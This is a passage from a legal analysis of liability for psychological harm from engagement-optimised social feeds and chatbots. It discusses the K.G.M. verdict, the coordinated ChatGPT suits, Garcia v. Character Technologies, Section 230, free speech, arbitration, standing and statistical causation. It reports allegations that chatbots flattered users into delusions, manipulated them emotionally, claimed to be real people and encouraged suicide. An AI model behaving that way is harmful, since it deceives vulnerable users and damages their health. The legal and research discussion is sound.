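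The jury considered two theories, neither of which requires a platform to be a product. The first was that each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform. The second, which Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts at the centre of the case, was that the companies had breached a duty to warn of the risks of using the platforms. The jury found negligence, although Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) described the result as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. That description is a fair account of what the plaintiff's lawyers argued.

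Her lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". All of these except the filters serve to prolong use or bring people back, so the case was about engagement optimisation in a broad sense. But they are interface features, and a jury can condemn endless scrolling without considering how the company ranks posts. The jurors also had instructions to disregard the content Kaley saw. A plaintiff who attacked the ranking goal would find it much harder to keep content out of the case, since ranking only affects which posts people see. K.G.M. therefore only indirectly supports the idea that a feed is defective because of what it maximises.

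The evidence about what Meta knew came largely from its own files. According to one document, to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although its minimum age was 13. In his closing argument, the plaintiff's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed to documents that he said showed senior people at both companies knew their products were hurting children. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. He was assuming that use is evidence of benefit, which is also the assumption behind engagement metrics. That assumption is least convincing in a case like this one, where the plaintiff says she couldn't stop.

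Meta blamed Kaley's problems on her turbulent home life. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse, and the company said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. By its figures, she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors did not have to find that the platforms alone had caused her illness, only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

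The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found both companies liable on 25 March 2026. It awarded 3 million dollars in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It found that both had acted with malice, which allowed it to consider punitive damages. After further argument the same day, it added 2.1 million dollars against Meta and 900,000 against YouTube, bringing their totals to 4.2 million and 1.8 million. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it," though Lanier had expected a larger sum.

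The case bears directly on non-physical harm, because Kaley's main complaints were depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Her award suggests that a jury will treat diagnosed mental illness as a real injury and grant large damages for it. California law was favourable to her. Since *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), the state's highest court has allowed some plaintiffs to recover for serious distress without physical injury, provided the defendant owed the duty directly to them. Her age also helped, and Nora, an adult who chose to install a companion app, would have a less sympathetic case on the same evidence.

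Meta and Google both said they would appeal. The jury's verdict concerned one person's childhood and binds only the parties, so it does not settle whether companies owe users a duty to avoid causing mental illness through the design of their products. Only an appeal court could set a rule on that question for the other cases.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The California suits against OpenAI apply the same theories more directly to the training goal, and the plaintiffs still rely on strict liability. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Their central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

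San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together on 3 February as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. One judge now manages evidence and legal arguments for all of them, although each can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam Raine's father and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The order also paused arguments over the complaints' legal sufficiency until a coordinating judge took over.

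The lawyers who asked for coordination criticised several of ChatGPT's design choices in their supporting memorandum. They said its memory stored intimate details between conversations, its manner imitated human empathy, and its heightened sycophancy mirrored and affirmed users' emotions. They also said it pushed for conversations of many turns and was available at all hours, so that it could take the place of other people. The original eight complaints all concern GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. They allege strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and for failure to warn, as well as unfair business practices.

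Of the plaintiffs' allegations, sycophancy comes closest to describing a proxy goal, and they can attack a design decision that OpenAI itself described in its account of the April update. Memory and constant availability will be harder to prove defective under a risk-utility test. Many people want an assistant that remembers their work and answers at night, and the plaintiffs would have to propose a design that keeps those benefits.

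OpenAI's main answer on product liability is that ChatGPT is "a software-based service". In its November 2025 response to the Raine complaint, it also denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse that breached ChatGPT's terms. The misuse argument has some force where a user got around a safeguard, but very little against a complaint that the chatbot flattered the user, because confiding in a chatbot and believing its praise are ordinary, foreseeable ways to use it.

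By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still listed whether the chatbot is a product or a service among the central legal questions. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a parallel federal case over two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

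Most public attention has gone to the deaths. Five of the original eight cases concern people who died: Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Their families do not have to persuade a court that mental suffering alone deserves compensation, because the law has long allowed claims for wrongful death. Four of the families also argue that a breach of California's law against aiding suicide is itself proof of negligence. A survivor of a delusion has no equivalent statute to rely on. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help every plaintiff, but a large award to a bereaved family would be a poor guide to what Nora could recover.

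The other three original plaintiffs are alive. Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts. Allan Brooks alleges only a delusional disorder, so his case is the purest test of non-physical harm among the eight. In two newer, similar suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works suffered psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT and are now recovering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the organisation expects both suits to join the San Francisco proceeding.

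These plaintiffs are better placed than most unhappy users because they allege a recognised illness and have dated logs of the model's replies. Even so, to recover under strict liability, Brooks would need a court to rule that ChatGPT is a product and that strict liability covers a mental disorder without bodily injury. In negligence, Brooks might not need the first ruling, just as K.G.M. did not.

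## What can stop a claim before a court reaches its merits?

A judge can dismiss a suit without deciding whether a system pursued a bad goal or made anyone ill. American defendants can invoke Section 230, which limits liability for other people's content, as well as the First Amendment, the terms the user accepted, and limits on who may sue and on class actions.

### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A defendant who relies on it has to show three things:

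1. It provides an interactive computer service, a term that covers nearly every website and app.
2. The claim would make it liable as a publisher, for instance for showing, arranging or failing to remove content.
3. The content came from someone else. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider.

Under Section 230, someone libelled in a social network post can sue the user who posted it but not the network, whereas a newspaper can be liable for printing the same words in a letter. Section 230 also blocks claims for lost money. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a class action over adverts in which scammers posed as financial professionals, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the adverts.

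Plaintiffs try to avoid the statute by suing over the service's own design. This worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where parents of young men killed in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case proceed because the parents' claim did not depend on anything another user posted.

Claims over ranking are a harder case. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge hearing the teenage addiction suits, ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could sue over weak age checks and parental controls. But she held that Section 230 barred their product claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement, so on her view the statute protects a feed's proxy goal from those claims.

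TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that opposes most regulation of online speech, argues that plaintiffs who challenge "design choices" are really challenging publishing decisions. This argument is persuasive when a plaintiff complains that a feed showed a girl too many dieting videos. It is much less persuasive for autoplay, which would keep her watching in the same way whatever the videos were about.

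Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendation algorithms. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that it does, because matching posts to users is part of publishing. The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a suit over a ten-year-old who died after attempting a dangerous challenge she had seen in her feed. It reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not information from someone else. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit ruled against a girl who had hidden during a racist church shooting and alleged that Facebook's algorithm had made the gunman's views more extreme. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reports. According to the think tank AEI, some Ninth Circuit judges favoured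 the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Doe v. Meta Platforms* in April 2026. Meta had told the Supreme Court in *M.P.* that the appeals courts had no disagreement that warranted its review. By August 2026, however, Meta was asking the Court to interpret Section 230 in a Nevada case, through its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

Survivors and relatives of the people killed in a 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket sued social media companies for helping to radicalise the gunman. In November 2026, New York's highest court ruled for the companies by four votes to three. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the court dismissed the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit because the gunman's decision to kill broke the chain of causation, and that it did not rely on Section 230. In a footnote, the majority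 limited this conclusion to cases where the addictive features harmed someone other than the plaintiff. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who voted with the majority, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged wrongful design of addictive products. A New York user who sues over her own illness would therefore start with four sympathetic judges out of seven on that point.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit also made Section 230 less useful to defendants by holding in *California v. Meta* that it is a defence to liability, not a protection from being sued. Meta therefore could not immediately appeal Gonzalez Rogers's refusal to dismiss the case, and Daily Journal reports that this left the case free to go to trial. This matters a great deal for claims about proxy goals, because plaintiffs need discovery to find out what a company told its system to maximise. Cope (2026),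 in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services without Meta's money will have to pay for long lawsuits they would eventually win, and will remove users' posts to avoid them. The cost of such lawsuits is a serious problem for a small forum, but hardly for a company large enough to run A/B tests on millions of people.

Section 230 is a poor fit for text written by a chatbot. When Nora's companion tells her that it will miss her, no other user wrote the message. The company might argue that the words came from its training data or from Nora's own prompts, but it would still have developed them at least in part. The company would have a better argument if the app repeated a colleague's gossip about Paul word for word, and a weak one if the model invented the theft. By October 2025, no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot suits,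 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech, and a court's award of damages counts as a limit. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar who writes for AEI, believes the amendment protects chatbot output. If it does, he writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026), a First Amendment defence would defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Chatbot output that flatters a user into a delusion would almost never meet that test.

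The main authority for a free-speech defence of feeds is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform that compiles other people's posts into its own feed is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor. For chatbots, FIRE, a free-speech organisation that supported the developer in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, compares AI to any other tool that people use to create expression. Users also have a right to receive speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that without protection, a government could dictate which political views a chatbot may express. The law professor Eugene Volokh added that emotional manipulation does not distinguish chatbots from art, since most great literature manipulates its readers, and that he would not want a jury to decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide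 too favourably.

Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over conduct. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, describes a chatbot's output as "purely a process of statistical correlation" that communicates no person's thoughts. His argument goes too far, because readers can learn ideas from a text no matter what produced it, and Branum's worry about censorship would remain. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, argues more carefully that even if the output is speech, some speech is unprotected, including threats and incitement.

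A narrower reply, better suited to proxy goals, is that the majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. A company that ranks posts purely by predicted watch time has chosen no message and would struggle to explain what it was expressing. But in practice, companies also demote spam and hateful posts, and they would cite those rules as their editorial expression.

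If a feed is the platform's own speech, the company has a stronger First Amendment defence but, under *Anderson*, loses Section 230 protection. In 2025, a mid-level New York court concluded in the Buffalo case that platforms therefore win either way. That doesn't follow for a feed that only maximises use, because such a feed may express nothing. The company then has to rely on Section 230 alone, and a plaintiff can argue that the goal is the company's own design. In the Second and Fourth Circuits, that argument would probably fail.

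### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the Character.AI app in April 2023. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and allegedly some of the technology.

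Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on the motions to dismiss in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller was once allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human has made any expressive choice when a platform's owners leave the decision to an AI tool.

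On product liability, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia complained about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of these alleged design defects.

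Most of the suit survived:

- Strict liability, negligence and failure to warn. By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were able to control, which was enough for a duty of care in Florida.
- Negligence based on breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online with a child.
- Deceptive and unfair trade practices, because characters allegedly insisted that they were real people.
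- Unjust enrichment, for the 9.99 dollars a month that Sewell paid and for his personal data, which the company allegedly used to hold his attention and so collect more data.
- Wrongful death.
- Claims that Google had made a component of the app and had aided the company's wrongdoing.

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow it to be amended. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for conduct to be outrageous enough to support this claim, and Sewell interacted with the app only through screens. The conduct was also directed at him, not at his mother, who wasn't present.

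Garcia's lawyers overstated their success. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the outputs "are not protected speech", but Conway had only declined to hold that they were. Critics found her reasoning inconsistent. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* points out that a few pages later she called the chatbot's output "expressions", though it approves of limiting the product claims to the app's defects.

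Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. Conway refused, according to BASIS Independent's *Week 2.5*, a student's account of the case. In January 2026, news outlets reported that the company, its founders and Google were settling *Garcia* and several similar suits, so no appeals court reviewed her order. OpenAI has since raised the same First Amendment defence. In September 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman whose husband was killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

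Conway's distinction does not clearly settle how to treat a proxy goal, because a training goal is a design choice that acts only through words. One test is what the company would have to change. A chatbot could still express any opinion on any subject if a court made the company stop rewarding session length. But an order to reduce flattery would require a jury to judge how far the chatbot should agree with people, which is closer to judging content. This defence is therefore less likely to defeat Nora's complaint about bedtime messages than Allan Brooks's complaint that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, unless Brooks can base his case on the approval signal used in training.

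The defence mainly threatens claims for psychological harm. It would do little against Amina's claim, because charging people different interest rates is not expression. Courts have also long allowed liability for defamation and misleading advertising, within limits.

### Terms of use

Most software comes with a disclaimer that denies the developer's liability for whatever the software does. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that manufacturers of physical goods once used such clauses too, until strict liability spread and judges stopped enforcing them. Under the Third Restatement, a disclaimer cannot defeat a product liability claim for harm to a person. The disclaimer would therefore not defeat Nora's claim if the court classed the app as a product and accepted depression as harm to a person. Victor lost only money, so the disclaimer could still bind him.

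An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and usually comes with a class waiver, a promise not to sue as part of a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers challenged a $30.22 sales tax charge on phones advertised as free. California law would have let them proceed as a class despite the waiver, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode the state rule. Class waivers therefore protect companies that take small sums from many users. Some law firms now file thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which can cost a company more in fees than the claims are worth. But arbitration is generally private, so documents like those that damaged Meta in the K.G.M. trial might never become public.

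An adult who clicks "I agree" is normally bound by an app's terms even if she didn't read them, provided the app displayed them clearly enough. California's highest court limited this rule in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) for a remedy that bears directly on proxy goals. It held that a contract cannot take away a consumer's right to ask for an order protecting the general public, such as an order to stop a deceptive practice.

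Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia did so for any contract Sewell had made. A minor may still have to go to arbitration first. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), the Seventh Circuit held that an arbitrator had to decide whether a young Snapchat user's age released her from the terms.

Paul never agreed to the app's terms, so they cannot stop his defamation claim. Arbitration clauses also do not bind state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026. Even a developer's business partner may be unable to use the developer's arbitration clause. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

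### Standing and class actions

To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. During the period at issue, it had sent businesses reports on only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. The others had suffered nothing like the harms courts traditionally recognise, just as a defamatory letter harms no one if its writer leaves it in a desk drawer. Breach of a statute was not enough by itself, and neither was a risk of future harm that never materialised.

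Under this rule, if the companion app invented stories about a thousand people but showed anyone only the stories about two hundred of them, the other eight hundred could not claim damages in federal court. A user who dislikes having her feed tuned for watch time but can't show that it affected her would also fail. Victor has lost money and Amina has paid more for credit, so both have concrete injuries. Nora's diagnosed depression is a stronger basis for a claim than anxiety alone about what the app might do, because the Court left open whether such anxiety is enough.

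Standing also limits which remedies a plaintiff can seek. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show that she herself faces future harm. If Nora has permanently deleted the app, a federal judge may refuse to order the company to change its goal, although she can still claim damages. State courts, including the one hearing the San Francisco ChatGPT cases, set their own standing rules, and many of those rules are less strict.

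A plaintiff with standing may still be unable to bring a class action on behalf of others. Under the federal rules, a judge certifies a class for damages only if questions common to its members predominate over individual ones. What the company trained its system to maximise is a common question, but whether the system made a particular user ill is an individual one that depends on how long she used it, what it told her, her earlier health and what else was happening in her life. In a national class, the court would also have to apply different states' rules on emotional distress. If 50,000 users each needed a half-day hearing, one judge sitting 250 days a year would need 100 years to hear them all.

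The Supreme Court gave a similar warning when it rejected a vast class of people exposed to asbestos in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). This is why the social media and ChatGPT suits proceed as coordinated individual cases with test trials. A judge can also certify a class for one issue, such as whether the goal was defective, and leave each person's injury for later. That would suit claims about a proxy goal well, but someone would still have to pay for the individual trials.

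Claims for money are easier to group if every member paid the same hidden charge. Victor's claim is harder to group because some users who bought virtual gifts were manipulated and others enjoyed them. If the company's experiment showed how much more users spent on average because of the pleas of loneliness, his lawyers could use that figure to estimate the group's total loss. They would still need a way to tell which purchases the pleas had caused.

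## How can anyone prove that the system's goal caused the harm?

If Nora's negligence claim reaches a jury, she will have to prove that the company's carelessness caused her depression. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether this kind of app can cause depression, from specific causation, whether it caused hers. Nora's companion would have talked to her every evening whatever its developers had tuned it for, so she also has to show that the proxy goal made a difference to her depression. Similarly, a feed's operator can argue that a user who fell ill after watching hundreds of dieting videos would have found them under any ranking rule.

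The usual legal test is the but-for test, under which the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. If the wrongful act is tuning the app for session length, the jury has to imagine Nora spending the same eight months with a companion tuned for something else. She should define the wrongful act that broadly because, as Ifländer and colleagues argue, such harm builds up gradually. If a jury applied the test separately to each post about self-harm in a teenager's feed, it would probably find that no single post caused the harm. It could still find that the ranking goal did, because that goal influenced which posts the teenager saw.

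Under the but-for test, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause. Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for cases like this, where each cause is sufficient. In California, where the K.G.M. jury used the test, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. The test helps Nora if the company points out that she was also lonely and overworked, since a harm can have several substantial factors. But outside cases like the two fires, California courts generally don't count conduct as a cause if the same harm would have occurred without it.

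The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable company could have foreseen. The company's own research can meet this requirement long before anyone has proved causation.

### Experiments on feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter (now X), provides the most direct evidence that a ranking goal affects people's feelings. For each of 806 recruited users, the audit collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The engagement ranking's tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Sadness rose by 0.09 and anxiety by 0.12, but happiness also rose by 0.12. Readers of political tweets were 0.37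 standard deviations angrier and said they wanted fewer tweets of that kind. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues also separated the effect of the ranking goal from the effect of the content. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a third feed from those the person most wanted to see. It was happier and less angry than the engagement feed, though both drew on the same pool. A plaintiff could cite this against a company that blames the posts alone. A defence lawyer would reply that the audit measured reactions to individual tweets on one day. The participants were also younger than Twitter's overall user base, and other researchers have looked for lasting changes in users' beliefs and found none.

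Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed people's real feeds for a week. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democracy, then moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that people who saw fewer such posts ended up about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. While scrolling, they also rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

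The researchers changed which posts people saw but not X's ranking goal. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that ranking affects mood, but only indirect evidence that optimising for engagement causes harm. It may be more useful to a plaintiff who has to propose an alternative design, because the changes did not significantly affect how long people spent on X.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment that tested X's algorithm as a whole. It randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant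 effect on well-being.

That result would weaken a claim that such a feed makes people depressed, although an average across adult users can hide serious harm to a few. Another finding helps plaintiffs. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions, apparently because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it. A company therefore can't show that a feature was harmless just by removing it and observing that users stay the same.

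### Experiments on chatbots

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe the best-known trial of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. They followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes.

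This trial is limited evidence for either side. The researchers did not randomise how long anyone used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, and nobody got one trained towards a different goal, so the null result can't rule out engagement optimisation as a cause of harm.

For the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from OpenAI's own records and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice mode users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was correlated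 with signs of dependence. These are rough descriptions, because users chose whether to answer the survey and the classifiers made mistakes. But OpenAI employees helped write the paper, so after its publication the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee dependence among heavy users.

Phang and colleagues also report that in the trial, voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. An expert witness should be wary of that adjustment in a case about a proxy goal, because it compares people with equal usage. If session-length tuning harms Nora by keeping her on the app for five hours instead of two, comparing her with other five-hour users removes most of the harm from the estimate.

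Later studies reached different results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to an AI companion or to word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 21 days of daily chats had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This resembles Nora's story, but the study did not assign users at random, and 63 percent did not return for the second survey.

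On this evidence, a plaintiff can show fairly convincingly that an engagement goal makes a feed angrier. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a flattering model provides similar evidence for chatbots. The evidence that these systems cause a diagnosed illness is much weaker. All these studies relied on what people reported about themselves, mostly over days or weeks, and a judge could reasonably ask an expert for more evidence before letting a jury hear that such an app causes depression.

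### From an average to one person

Even excellent evidence about a population may not prove an individual's case. Suppose the companion app has a million users, and 10 percent of them would become depressed in a given year even if the developers had chosen a better goal. Tuning the app for session length raises that share to 10.5 percent. The number of depressed users rises from 100,000 to 105,000, so the company has made 5,000 people ill.

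Nora is one of the 105,000. If nothing else distinguishes her from the rest, the probability that the goal caused her illness is 5,000 divided by 105,000, or 4.8 percent. In a civil case she needs more than 50 percent. If R is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it, the probability is

(R − 1) / R,

which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. Some American courts therefore look for a doubled risk when a plaintiff relies on statistics alone. Every one of the 105,000 could lose on this ground, although the company caused 5,000 of the illnesses.

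The formula assumes that the goal prevented no illness. If the goal made 8,000 people ill and kept 3,000 others well, the net increase would still be 5,000, but the probability that it caused Nora's illness would be 7.6 percent. The formula also ignores people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner or more severely because of the goal. Correcting for these omissions favours plaintiffs, but the corrections would have to be very large to raise the probability from 5 percent to 50.

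A plaintiff does better by showing that she belongs to a group at much higher risk. Suppose all 5,000 extra cases occur among the 40,000 heaviest users. If 10 percent of that group would have become depressed anyway, the goal caused 5,000 of the group's 9,000 cases, and the probability that it caused Nora's depression rises to 56 percent. But heavy users may well have been unhappier to begin with. If 20 percent of them would have become depressed anyway, the probability falls to 38 percent and she loses. The experts also need to sort people by how much they used the app before the company changed its goal, since the new goal turns some people into heavy users.

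Nora can add evidence about herself. Her records might show no earlier depression, and her sleep might have worsened in the week the company introduced its bedtime messages. If she then improved after deleting the app, a psychiatrist who had considered her job, health and family could testify that the messages were the most likely cause. A history of depression would weaken this reasoning but not end the claim, because a defendant is liable for making an existing illness worse.

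A null result from an academic study is weak evidence that a system caused no harm, because the study may be too small to detect a small effect. Researchers would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 10.5 percent. A trial with 981 participants would probably miss that rise. A company with a million users could run a large enough trial as an ordinary A/B test.

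### What discovery adds

In discovery, Nora's lawyers can ask for three kinds of record that outside researchers rarely get:

- Logged objectives. These show which signals the company rewarded, how heavily it weighted them and when it changed the weights.
- Internal experiments. Chance decided which users got the bedtime messages, so if those users slept less than the others, the messages are the likely reason. This avoids the problem in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where users chose how long to talk.
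- Holdout groups. Companies sometimes withhold a feature from a small random share of users for months to measure its long-term effect. For a harm that builds up slowly, this is much better evidence than a test that lasted a week.

Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to internal user identifiers and compared the answers with automated labels for each person's conversations, without any human reading the conversations. A company with a holdout group could use the same method to check whether a feature increased signs of dependence.

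Logs can also help an expert separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the content. For a feed, she could take the posts available on a particular night and rank them again by a different goal, much as Milli and colleagues did with 20 tweets. For a chatbot, she could give Nora's conversation up to some point to versions of the model trained with different weights, and compare their next replies. This comparison is reliable for the next reply but becomes guesswork after several, because Nora would have responded differently to a different message. It would also test the company's likely defence that the model was already flattering before anyone trained it on user approval.

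*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) treats causation as a technical challenge because AI failures often come from design choices rather than a discrete defect. Discovery helps, but most companies measure use far more carefully than health. Comparison with a holdout group may therefore show that a feature added 30 minutes of daily use without showing whether it affected depression. A court or settlement can require a company to start measuring harm, but the results would come too late for Nora. In feeds, the algorithm may also affect the comparison group. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm changes what people write, so even users with a chronological feed see posts by people who have learned what the algorithm rewards. The measured difference would then understate the algorithm's full effect.

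### When the jury blames the user

A company that caused the harm can still argue that the plaintiff was partly at fault. Nora chose to stay up, ignored her friends' calls and could have deleted the app. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how American states translate a jury's percentages into money. If Nora's loss is 100,000 dollars, she would receive:

| Rule on the plaintiff's fault | Nora 30 percent at fault | Nora 60 percent at fault |
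|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, as in California | 70,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
| Comparative negligence with a bar at 50 or 51 percent, as in most states | 70,000 dollars | nothing |
| Contributory negligence, as in a few states | nothing | nothing |

The District of Columbia still applies contributory negligence to most ordinary negligence claims. Nora's best route to compensation for distress is the District's *Hedgepeth* decision, but she could recover nothing if a jury found her even slightly careless. She would argue that staying up late was the behaviour the company had tuned its app to produce. Courts accept a similar argument when a hospital fails to protect a suicidal patient, because the hospital had a duty to guard against the very act it blames on the patient. It is uncertain whether they would extend that argument to an adult using a companion app.

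Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide blame when an AI system is involved. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

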